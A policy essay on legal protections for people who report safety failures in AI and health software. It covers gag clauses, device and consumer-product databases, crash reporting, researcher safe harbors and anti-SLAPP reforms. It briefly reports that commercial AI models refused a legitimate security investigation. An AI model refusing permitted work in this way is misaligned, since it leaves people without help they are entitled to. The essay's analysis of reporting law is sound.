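In 2009 the sociologist Ross Koppel and the software designer David Kreda criticized the contracts under which hospitals bought electronic record systems. Hold-harmless clauses made clinicians responsible for errors even if the software was faulty. Vendors argued that they couldn't practice medicine, so clinicians should catch the mistakes. Respiratory Therapy reported that many contracts also forbade hospitals to disclose software problems, even to other customers using the same product. Koppel and Kreda's proposed remedies included changes to legal standards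 that would make disclosure easier, according to Penn Medicine.

Their article was a commentary and did not survey contracts. But a task force of the American Medical Informatics Association also called the hold-harmless clauses unethical, according to Aller and Weiner's *Hold harmless clauses in health care IT contracts*. In 2015 journalists obtained 11 hospital contracts through public records requests and found ten with clauses that could keep large amounts of information from the public.

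Congress addressed the secrecy but not the hold-harmless clauses. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a developer that wants federal certification for its health software may not restrict communication about certain subjects. The detailed rule, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, lists six: usability, security, users' experiences, how people have used the software, how well it exchanges data with other systems, and the developer's business practices on sharing health records. The developer can't enforce an old gag clause on these subjects and must remove it when the contract is next renewed or changed.

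The rule has exceptions. A developer can stop its own employees and contractors from speaking, protect parts of the software that users don't see, and keep testers quiet about what they learned before release. It can also protect its intellectual property, but it can't ban fair use. None of these exceptions applies when someone reports a hazard to a government agency, an accreditation body or a patient safety organization. The developer can't restrict such a report even if it contains confidential information, and because the protection covers "any person or entity", it appears to include the developer's own staff.

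If the sepsis tool were certified, its vendor probably couldn't use a contract to stop the hospital from publishing that the tool caught 67 of 100 cases, because that is information about users' experience. The vendor could object if the hospital published how the tool calculates its scores. But the rule restrains only the vendor, so the hospital could still discipline the doctor for speaking without permission. The rule also provides no defense to a defamation claim.

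The rule's biggest gap is that it applies only to certified health IT, a limit that the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), which runs the certification program, explains in *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022). The vendor of a general-purpose chatbot that doctors use can therefore put a gag clause in its contract, and so can the vendor of an uncertified sepsis tool, even if the tool reads patients' data from a certified record system.

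A new federal rule will loosen the certification program. ONC proposed it in December 2025 and published the final version, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on October 28, 2026. Most of it takes effect on December 27. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final rule as much less sweeping than the proposal.

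The ban on gag clauses should survive in some form, because it rests on a statute that ONC can't repeal. In its fact sheet on the proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC singled out for cuts the developer obligations on real-world testing and on reporting how customers use the software. A hospital relying on the ban should still check the wording of section 170.403 after December 27. The ban could also cover less if developers stop certifying products that no longer need certification.

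According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the HTI-5 rule drops the requirement for AI "model cards", which describe how a tool was built and tested. For a certified tool, a hospital might have learned from the model card how the vendor arrived at 90 percent.

There is little evidence on whether the ban has led hospitals to share more problems. Vendors acknowledge the ban, as in ModMed's *Communication Condition of Certification Notice*, but such notices don't show that cautious hospital lawyers have changed their advice.

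### Patient safety organizations and device reports

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals and clinicians send confidential reports to patient safety organizations, which analyze errors from many hospitals. With narrow exceptions, nobody can obtain these reports for a lawsuit or use them as evidence. The law also bars hospitals from punishing employees who make these reports in good faith.

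The privilege doesn't cover the original medical records. If the hospital prepared its review of 100 cases for a patient safety organization, a patient's lawyer probably couldn't get the review but could still get the patient's chart and pay an expert to study it. Courts have disagreed about how far the privilege extends, particularly about whether it covers documents that state law requires hospitals to keep.

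The law also restricts what the hospital itself can disclose from the protected review, so a hospital that may want to publish its count should decide early which work to do inside the protected system and which outside it. Otherwise, a law meant to encourage reporting could give the hospital another reason not to tell anyone else.

In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department reported that more than half of hospitals worked with a patient safety organization and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. These findings don't show that fewer patients were hurt.

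Reports about medical devices are more public. Hospitals must tell the FDA and the manufacturer if a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, and must tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. Manufacturers must report these deaths and injuries to the FDA, along with certain malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

Under FDA regulations, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device, the company or the hospital caused the harm, and hospitals and manufacturers can say so in the report itself. A federal statute gives hospitals and their staff stronger protection by keeping their reports out of private lawsuits unless they knew the information was false. Manufacturers' reports don't get this protection.

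The FDA publishes most device reports in an online database that names the manufacturer and the product but not the patient or the hospital. For years the FDA let some manufacturers file summaries that the public could not see. It ended that program in 2019 and released millions of the hidden records. The FDA warns that many problems go unreported and that the database can't be used to calculate failure rates, because it doesn't show how often people used each device.

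This system suits the family's case better than the hospital's count. If the FDA treats the sepsis tool as a device, the hospital might have to report the father's death, because the missing alert may have contributed to it. The hospital would not have to report any of the 33 missed cases unless that case may have led to a death or serious injury. It could report the pattern voluntarily, but the rules are designed for devices that fail in a particular event, and an AI tool's failure may be visible only across many cases.

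### Consumer products and the Company Doe case

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees products such as toys and cribs, must be unusually careful about naming manufacturers. It must normally give a company 15 days' notice and a chance to comment before releasing information that identifies it. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair. When a company reports a possible defect in its own product, as the law sometimes requires, the CPSC generally must keep the report secret unless the company agrees to disclosure or the agency takes formal action.

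These rules protect companies from official accusations that turn out to be wrong, but can also delay warnings. In 2019 the CPSC accidentally gave *Consumer Reports* data that named manufacturers. The magazine used the data to link Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play baby sleeper to more than 30 deaths, and the company recalled about 4.7 million sleepers within days.

Congress had already created a faster route in 2008. Consumers, doctors and public agencies can submit reports of harm to a public database, SaferProducts.gov. The CPSC sends each report to the manufacturer and normally publishes it 10 business days later, with any comment the manufacturer wants to add. It doesn't publish the reporter's name and gives it to the manufacturer only if the reporter agrees. If the manufacturer shows that a report is materially inaccurate, the CPSC must correct it or leave it out.

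In 2011 Ergobaby, which makes baby carriers, sued to stop the CPSC from publishing a database report that linked its product to a baby's death. A federal judge in Maryland let the company sue under the name "Company Doe" and sealed much of the case. In 2012 he ruled for the company because he found the report misleading, and he barred the CPSC from publishing it. The agency dropped its appeal, but consumer groups challenged the secrecy. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the seal and the false name violated the public's right of access to the courts.

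The company may well have been right that the report was inaccurate, and a false account of a death would have frightened parents without making them safer. But for nearly three years the public could not find out which product the dispute was about or judge whether the court had decided correctly. Under the later ruling, a company can still challenge an inaccurate report, but doing so in secret is much harder.

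### Crash reports for automated driving

Since 2021 an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance systems. A crash can qualify if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The duty to report falls on the company, which can be fined for failing to do so, so the order doesn't protect individuals who report.

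NHTSA publishes the data with the companies' names. But companies can ask it to withhold details such as the software version and the description of what happened as confidential business information, and Tesla has routinely done so. The agency also relaxed the order in 2025, partly by no longer requiring reports of some less serious crashes that involved only driver assistance.

Companies can't be relied on to report incidents fully. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a separate $500,000 fine to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report.

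The published counts are also hard to interpret. A company whose cars automatically send it crash data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so a high count could mean either a dangerous system or a heavily used one.

### Hiding the reporter without hiding the product

| System | Is the reporter's name public? | Is the company or product named? | Can the public read individual reports? |
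|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation reports | No | Usually the aircraft model, not the airline | Many of them, without identifying details |
| Danish aviation reports | No | No | No, only annual reports |
| Patient safety organizations | No | Generally not | No |
| FDA device reports | Not if a hospital or patient made the report | Yes | Most of them |
| CPSC public database | No | Yes | Yes, with the company's comments |
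| Automated-driving crashes | Yes, because the company reports | Yes | Yes, but the company can have the description withheld |

The FDA and CPSC databases show that a system can protect reporters without hiding the product's name. Other systems are more secretive because pilots, controllers and hospitals are often reporting their own mistakes. A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice is reporting somebody else's product and gains little from keeping its name secret.

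Deployers are more like pilots, in that their reports may be partly an admission of fault. The hospital chose the alert threshold and kept using the tool, so it has good reason to want its name left out, or at least a rule that its report can't be used against it in court. That rule would do injured patients relatively little harm, provided they could still get their own records and the tool's alert history. A privilege that also covered the alert history would harm them much more, because that history might be the only proof that no alert fired.

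### Which features suit AI

The FAA's waiver is hard to copy because it depends on a penalty that the FAA controls. Pilots have a strong incentive to report because the receipt may save their license. A researcher testing a chatbot has no such license. The nearest equivalent is their account with the vendor, and no agency can promise that the vendor will leave it open. Protecting people who report suspected AI failures therefore means restraining vendors and employers, which usually takes a statute or their agreement.

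A neutral recipient like NASA would be easier to set up, but it could do less. NASA can send an alert to the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer, and the FAA can often order a change. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the right authority might be the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general, or there might be none. The recipient could still warn other users and send the vendor the report without the reporter's name. It would also need people to sort the reports. If a chatbot had 100 million users and one in 10,000 sent a report each month, the recipient would get 10,000 reports a month, about as many as NASA receives from all of US aviation.

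Removing names may also work less well for AI. Once NASA removes the date, airline and flight number, a reader will usually struggle to identify the pilot. But if a report quotes a prompt word for word, the vendor can search its logs and find the account that sent it. Paraphrasing the prompt would protect the reporter but make the failure harder to reproduce. The recipient could publish a paraphrase and give the vendor the exact prompt only if the reporter agreed. For a hospital tool with a few dozen customers, the problem is closer to Denmark's, and even the number of missed cases could reveal which hospital had reported.

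The ban on gag clauses transfers well to AI, because contracts silence AI reporters much as they silenced hospitals in 2009. It doesn't require reporters to be licensed or vendors to have a single regulator. But health software developers obey the ban to keep their certification, and most AI products have no equivalent certification that an agency could revoke. A ban on AI gag clauses would need another penalty, or could make the clauses unenforceable, as US law already does for clauses that forbid honest consumer reviews.

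The CPSC database's short comment period would also suit reports of suspected AI failures. Ten business days would give the sepsis vendor time to point out its first-hour exclusion, and readers would see the explanation beside the hospital's count. If the vendor needed more time to check, it could add a comment later.

Compulsory reporting by companies, which recent AI incident laws also require, doesn't depend on an individual brave enough to come forward. It works best when the company can tell that something has gone wrong. A car's sensors can detect a crash, but a chatbot's vendor may have a complete record of a conversation about sepsis without knowing that the patient died. The hospital knows about the death but may not know about the conversation. The first person able to connect the two may be a relative who finds the chat on the patient's phone.

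## Judging the proposed reforms

A relative who finds the chat on a patient's phone can usually publish it at little legal risk. A hospital that publishes its 33 missed cases may lose an indemnity, and a researcher who tests the chatbot may lose an account. No single reform would help all of them, so each proposal has to pass four tests:

- Which exposure does it remove: defamation, breach of contract, unlawful access or the loss of an indemnity?
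- Which reporters does it protect?
- Does it work before the reporter has spent a lot of money?
- Does the vendor keep a remedy against reports that are knowingly or recklessly false?

A law fails the third test if the doctor wins only after paying $460,000 in legal fees. Complete immunity fails the fourth because a competitor could invent 33 missed cases and the vendor would have no legal remedy.

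### Promises from vendors

In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling on AI companies to protect good-faith research. In the paper behind it, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would treat testing within its rules as authorized, make no section 1201 claim and waive any conflicting terms of use. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. Researchers would have to respect privacy, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

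These promises would cover any flaw in the system's behavior, so they could protect a study of bad medical advice. But their value depends on who decides whether the research was in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute post. If a company can decide this after reading a critical paper, its promise gives researchers very little protection. Longpre's team wanted the researcher's conduct judged against published rules, in court if necessary. That is fairer, though the researcher might have to pay a lawyer to prove compliance.

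The proposed wording is also unclear about defamation. It rules out "any legal action" against a researcher who follows the rules, but the specific promises concern only access and terms of use. A vendor could reasonably refuse to give up the right to sue over false statements. Such a vendor would do better to state this in the policy and to limit the right to statements the researcher published recklessly or knew were false.

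The paper suggests separating researchers from criminals by letting independent bodies decide who gets a protected account. These could be universities, nonprofits or the National AI Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources with researchers. Each organization would authorize its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse traced to its access keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data.

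This would make it harder for a vendor to exclude its critics, although the paper acknowledges that a vendor might accept only a few partners. A university that has to answer for misuse may turn down risky projects, and an independent researcher may have nobody to vouch for them. Such a scheme can also become very narrow. Britain's plan to protect security researchers from its computer-crime law would cover only about 300 of 69,600 researchers, or 0.4 percent, according to disclose.io's blog, *Running With Scissors* (2026).

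Vendors have adopted parts of the proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the second phrase might exclude a journalist or a hospital doctor. HackerOne launched its safe harbor framework on January 20, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the framework was meant to extend earlier protections for security researchers to AI. By mid-April, OpenAI had also launched a bounty program for reports of safety problems.

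Progress has been slow. Almost a year after the letter, Stanford HAI found that none of the seven developers it reviewed offered comprehensive protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government required them to.

A clear voluntary promise from a vendor is worth having because it works early and costs little. But it protects only people who test that vendor's products, and does almost nothing for hospitals, doctors or families.

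### A safe harbor in law

A statute could bind vendors that won't promise anything. But disclose.io's August 2026 review of ten state AI bills found that none included a safe harbor for good-faith security research.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* is mainly about people who use an AI model to test other systems. Most of the bills require large developers to plan for the risk that their models will help with cyberattacks. Developers may respond by blocking anything that looks like hacking, including requests from people with permission to test a system. Disclose.io labels this an inference. Developers were already blocking such requests. Investigators at the AI company Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model to analyze a break-in because commercial models refused their requests.

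Disclose.io proposes that other states copy Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack in their bills, which covers only access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization". It also proposes that each bill say it doesn't require developers to restrict or monitor good-faith security research on systems the user may test. Finally, it wants developers to publish what a researcher must do to count as "vetted", so that someone without an institution can qualify.

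These changes are sensible and take nothing away from vendors. They would help someone who uses a chatbot to look for weaknesses in the hospital's network with the hospital's permission, but not someone who tests whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice about sepsis, because that person is testing the chatbot itself.

Protecting that person would take a different law, probably a federal one. A state can limit contract claims and change its own computer-crime law, but it can't block claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or section 1201. Klyman and colleagues suggested that Congress expand the safe harbor for social media research in the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act to cover generative AI.

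A useful statute would treat testing within published rules as authorized, void any contract term that forbids it, and stop vendors from suspending accounts over it. Vendors could still sue over damaged systems, copied models and knowingly false statements. Good faith would be the hardest term to define. Latvia is considering a safe harbor that "protects outcomes, not intent", in the words of *Running With Scissors*. A court can more easily establish whether a test caused harm than why the researcher ran it, but a careful researcher who caused an accident might lose protection.

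### The federal bills

Early federal drafts focused more on employees than on outside researchers. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft, had a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* praised it for covering the whole industry and for giving employees rights that a contract couldn't waive. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, appears to have dropped that section, and disclose.io found no provision for security research in it either.

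Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and there are now two more bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on December 4, compares the three. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while FRONTIER and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organizations. Official testing of this kind could find flaws without exposing an outside researcher to a lawsuit. But the bills concern the most advanced models, so the sepsis tool would probably not be tested under them.

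The comparison does not mention a safe harbor for outside researchers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency, but does not mention a safe harbor either. Summaries can leave out provisions, so this is only weak evidence that the bills lack a safe harbor. The sponsors were still inviting comments on the text in November, which gives researchers a chance to ask for protection. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so states could add their own protections. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

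### Banning terms that silence safety reports

Legislators could extend the ban on gag clauses in contracts for certified health software to AI products generally. The new law would make a contract term unenforceable if it stopped someone from truthfully reporting a safety failure, including the failure rate and the test conditions. The hospital's lawyer could rely on the law before anyone published. It would not change defamation law, so vendors could still sue over false reports.

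Employees need the ban too. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", as Sayidali and colleagues recount. Laws that protect only reports of illegal conduct did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Whether such a law works can depend on whom it covers. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. A ban on gag terms should therefore protect "any person", as the health software rule does for reports to authorities.

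Voiding a clause doesn't remove it from the contract, and a doctor who reads it may not know it has no force. The law should therefore require vendors to delete such clauses, with fines for those that keep using them. It should also cover settlements, at least partly, so that a vendor could keep the amount it paid a family confidential but not the fact that its tool gave no alert.

The ban would do little to prevent covert retaliation. A vendor could decline to renew the hospital's contract and give another reason, and the hospital would struggle to prove the real one.

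### Protecting the indemnity

Another reform would require the vendor to keep indemnifying a hospital that makes a truthful safety report, unless the vendor shows that the report materially harmed the defense. Revealing a fact that the patient's lawyer would have found in the records anyway would not count as harm. Many states already apply a similar rule to insurers, who can't refuse a claim for late notice unless the delay harmed them.

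The rule should also cover the hospital's insurance. In the earlier example, a $2.5 million claim cost the hospital $100,000 with both indemnity and insurance, and the full amount with neither. A rule covering only the vendor's indemnity would protect $400,000, while one covering both would protect $2.4 million. A hospital on standard terms has no indemnity for patient claims, so only the insurance part would help it.

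Vendors might respond by charging more for indemnities, or stop offering them. That is a serious drawback, since few seem to cover patient injuries now.

A related rule could stop patients' lawyers from using the hospital's published review as proof that the tool caused an injury. Federal evidence rules already exclude a later repair as proof of fault, but many courts still admit the investigation that led to the repair.

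The rule should not exclude the review as proof of what the hospital knew. Otherwise the hospital could publish its findings, keep using the tool unchanged, and stop a patient injured later from showing the jury that the hospital knew of the danger. Most malpractice cases are in state courts, so each state would have to adopt the rule.

Neither rule would stop publicity from attracting claims from earlier patients, which could cost the hospital far more than losing the vendor's $400,000.

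### Making a defense affordable

Stronger anti-SLAPP laws would help anyone who publishes, including the doctor, the family and a journalist. Courts disagree over whether state anti-SLAPP laws apply in federal court. Congress could settle this by passing a federal law that provides for an early motion to dismiss, a pause in discovery and recovery of legal fees. Members of both parties proposed such a law, the Free Speech Protection Act, in December 2024, but that Congress ended a few weeks later without passing it.

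A new law should also cover contract claims in which the vendor's only loss comes from criticism, as most of X's claimed losses did in its case against CCDH. It should let a judge allow limited discovery into what the reporter knew, because a vendor with a good case might otherwise lose when the proof of actual malice is in messages it can't see.

Restoring immediate appeals is harder to judge. In the earlier example, an appeal cut the doctor's expected cost from $138,000 to $97,200. But IPVM's appeal took about two years, and a vendor that had really been defamed would have to wait that long while customers read the accusation.

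Even a good anti-SLAPP law helps only after the vendor has sued, and the doctor has to find a lawyer before recovering any fees. A legal defense fund could pay for that lawyer. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund supports good-faith security researchers, so a doctor who counted missed sepsis cases might not qualify. A similar fund for AI safety reports would need to cover more than security research.

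With $1 million, such a fund could pay for 16 anti-SLAPP motions at $60,000 each or two cases at $460,000 each. If a lawyer's reply to a threatening letter cost $2,000, the fund could pay for 500 replies. It would probably protect more reports by concentrating on letters, since many disputes end at that stage. It should check the evidence before it agrees to help, so that it doesn't pay to defend a fabricated accusation.

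### Confidential reports with limited immunity

A confidential channel could protect people who would never publish under their own names. A law would designate a neutral body to receive reports and would bar defamation claims, contract claims and workplace retaliation over them. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly made a false report would lose that protection. Complaints to regulators already have some of this protection, but the new law could extend it to reports made to a nonprofit.

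Confidential reporting could work very early, because a vendor that doesn't know who reported a failure can't threaten that person. As with complaints to regulators, immunity would not cover a public post making the same accusation. Even if the law protects the report, it should keep the underlying charts and alert history available to injured patients.

### Objections from vendors and the public

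Vendors worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. Klyman and colleagues answer that safety testing adds no risk, because hostile governments would find the flaws anyway. That goes too far, since a published jailbreak can reach people who could never have found it themselves. Longpre's paper has a better answer: anyone who breaks the rules loses protection and remains liable. But punishing someone doesn't take back weapon instructions they already have. Vendors could reasonably require advance approval for the most dangerous subjects, but a study of sepsis advice shouldn't need it.

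A competitor could also use these protections to spread false reports. Vendors should still be able to sue over false advertising and knowingly or recklessly false statements, and researchers should have to disclose who paid them. But excluding everyone with a commercial interest would be a mistake. A repair company hired Dragon Sector to examine Newag's trains, and Newag called the resulting accusation slander by a competitor. That exclusion would have left the researchers unprotected even if all their findings were correct.

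Courts take the risk to trade secrets seriously. In July 2026, according to *Running With Scissors*, a federal judge ordered published research on an iPhone exploit to be deleted on trade-secret grounds. But vendors shouldn't be able to treat a system's failure rate as a secret. A law could protect reports of what a system did and how often it failed without protecting the publication of its code or weights. Reporters who need internal documents to explain a failure could send them to a regulator in confidence.

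Making reporting safer could also produce more bad reports, especially now that AI can write them. The software project curl ended its bug bounty in early 2026 because of what disclose.io calls "AI slop". If a national channel received 10,000 reports a month and each took 20 minutes to sort, it would need about 21 full-time staff. If AI tools raised the volume to 100,000 reports a month, it would need more than 200.

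The channel could require the original output, the date and a statement that a person had checked the report, and could reject anything incomplete. It could also limit how many reports one person may file. These rules would discourage some honest users, so the form should accept a screenshot from someone who has nothing else. The law could also protect people who file reports without giving them a right to a reply or a payment, and this would remove one reason to send junk.

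The public may also object that a confidential system can hide a dangerous product. The channel should therefore normally name the product but not the reporter, as the CPSC database does. If only a few hospitals use the product, the vendor may guess who reported the problem, so the channel could wait and combine their reports. If patients are in immediate danger, however, it should issue the warning without waiting, even if the vendor may identify the reporter.

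### What each reform would change

The table assumes that legislators adopt the stronger versions described above:

| Reform | Defamation | Contract and account | Unlawful access | Indemnity and admissions | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safe harbor | Usually no help | Protects permitted testing | Removes that vendor's civil claims | No help | Researchers |
| Federal safe harbor | Usually no help | Protects permitted testing | Removes federal claims over permitted testing | No help | Researchers, including independents |
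| Ban on gag terms | No help | Removes contract claims, but not all retaliation | No help | No help | Hospitals, employees and researchers |
| Indemnity and admission rules | No help | No help | No help | Keep the cover and limit use of the report in court | Hospitals and other deployers |
| Stronger anti-SLAPP laws | Earlier dismissal and recovery of fees | Help if the claim is really about criticism | Little help | No help | Journalists, doctors and families |
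| Confidential reporting | Protects the report, but not a public post | Protects the report | No help | Can keep the report out of court | Doctors and employees |
| Legal defense fund | Pays for a lawyer | Pays for a lawyer | Pays for a lawyer | Little help | Independent researchers and freelancers |

### What would have helped at the hospital

The hospital would gain most from a ban on gag terms combined with the indemnity and insurance rule. It could then publish the count of 67 out of 100 without breaching its contract or losing its cover. It would still face claims from earlier patients, and it might still fear upsetting a vendor it depends on.

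The doctor needs protection from the hospital as well as from the vendor. A confidential channel and a law against retaliation, such as the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect the doctor when reporting to an authority. An anti-SLAPP law and a defense fund would help if the doctor published the count and the vendor sued. None of these reforms should protect a post saying "the vendor lied" if the doctor knew about the first-hour exclusion.

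The ban on gag terms would help the researcher most if it also covered the data agreement, because the hospital could then no longer block publication. But some hospitals might stop sharing data if they lost that power. A right to comment within 30 days would be a reasonable compromise. A safe harbor would help with tests of a public chatbot, but it wouldn't give the researcher access to a tool sold only to hospitals.

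Most of the reforms would not affect the family, because it has not signed any agreement or tested the tool. An anti-SLAPP law and a defense fund would make it safer for the family to say publicly that the tool gave no alert, but it would still need the hospital's records to support that statement.

The vendor's employee would benefit from a whistleblower law that covers the whole industry and from a ban on gag terms in employment and severance agreements. Neither would necessarily protect an interview that revealed trade secrets, or help the employee find another job.

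A strong anti-SLAPP law would better protect a journalist, and a freelancer would also need the fund or insurance. But both would still depend on someone else for the evidence. None of these reforms would force the vendor to explain its 90 percent figure. A duty to publish how a tool was tested might, but the new federal rule on certified health software drops the nearest equivalent, the model card.
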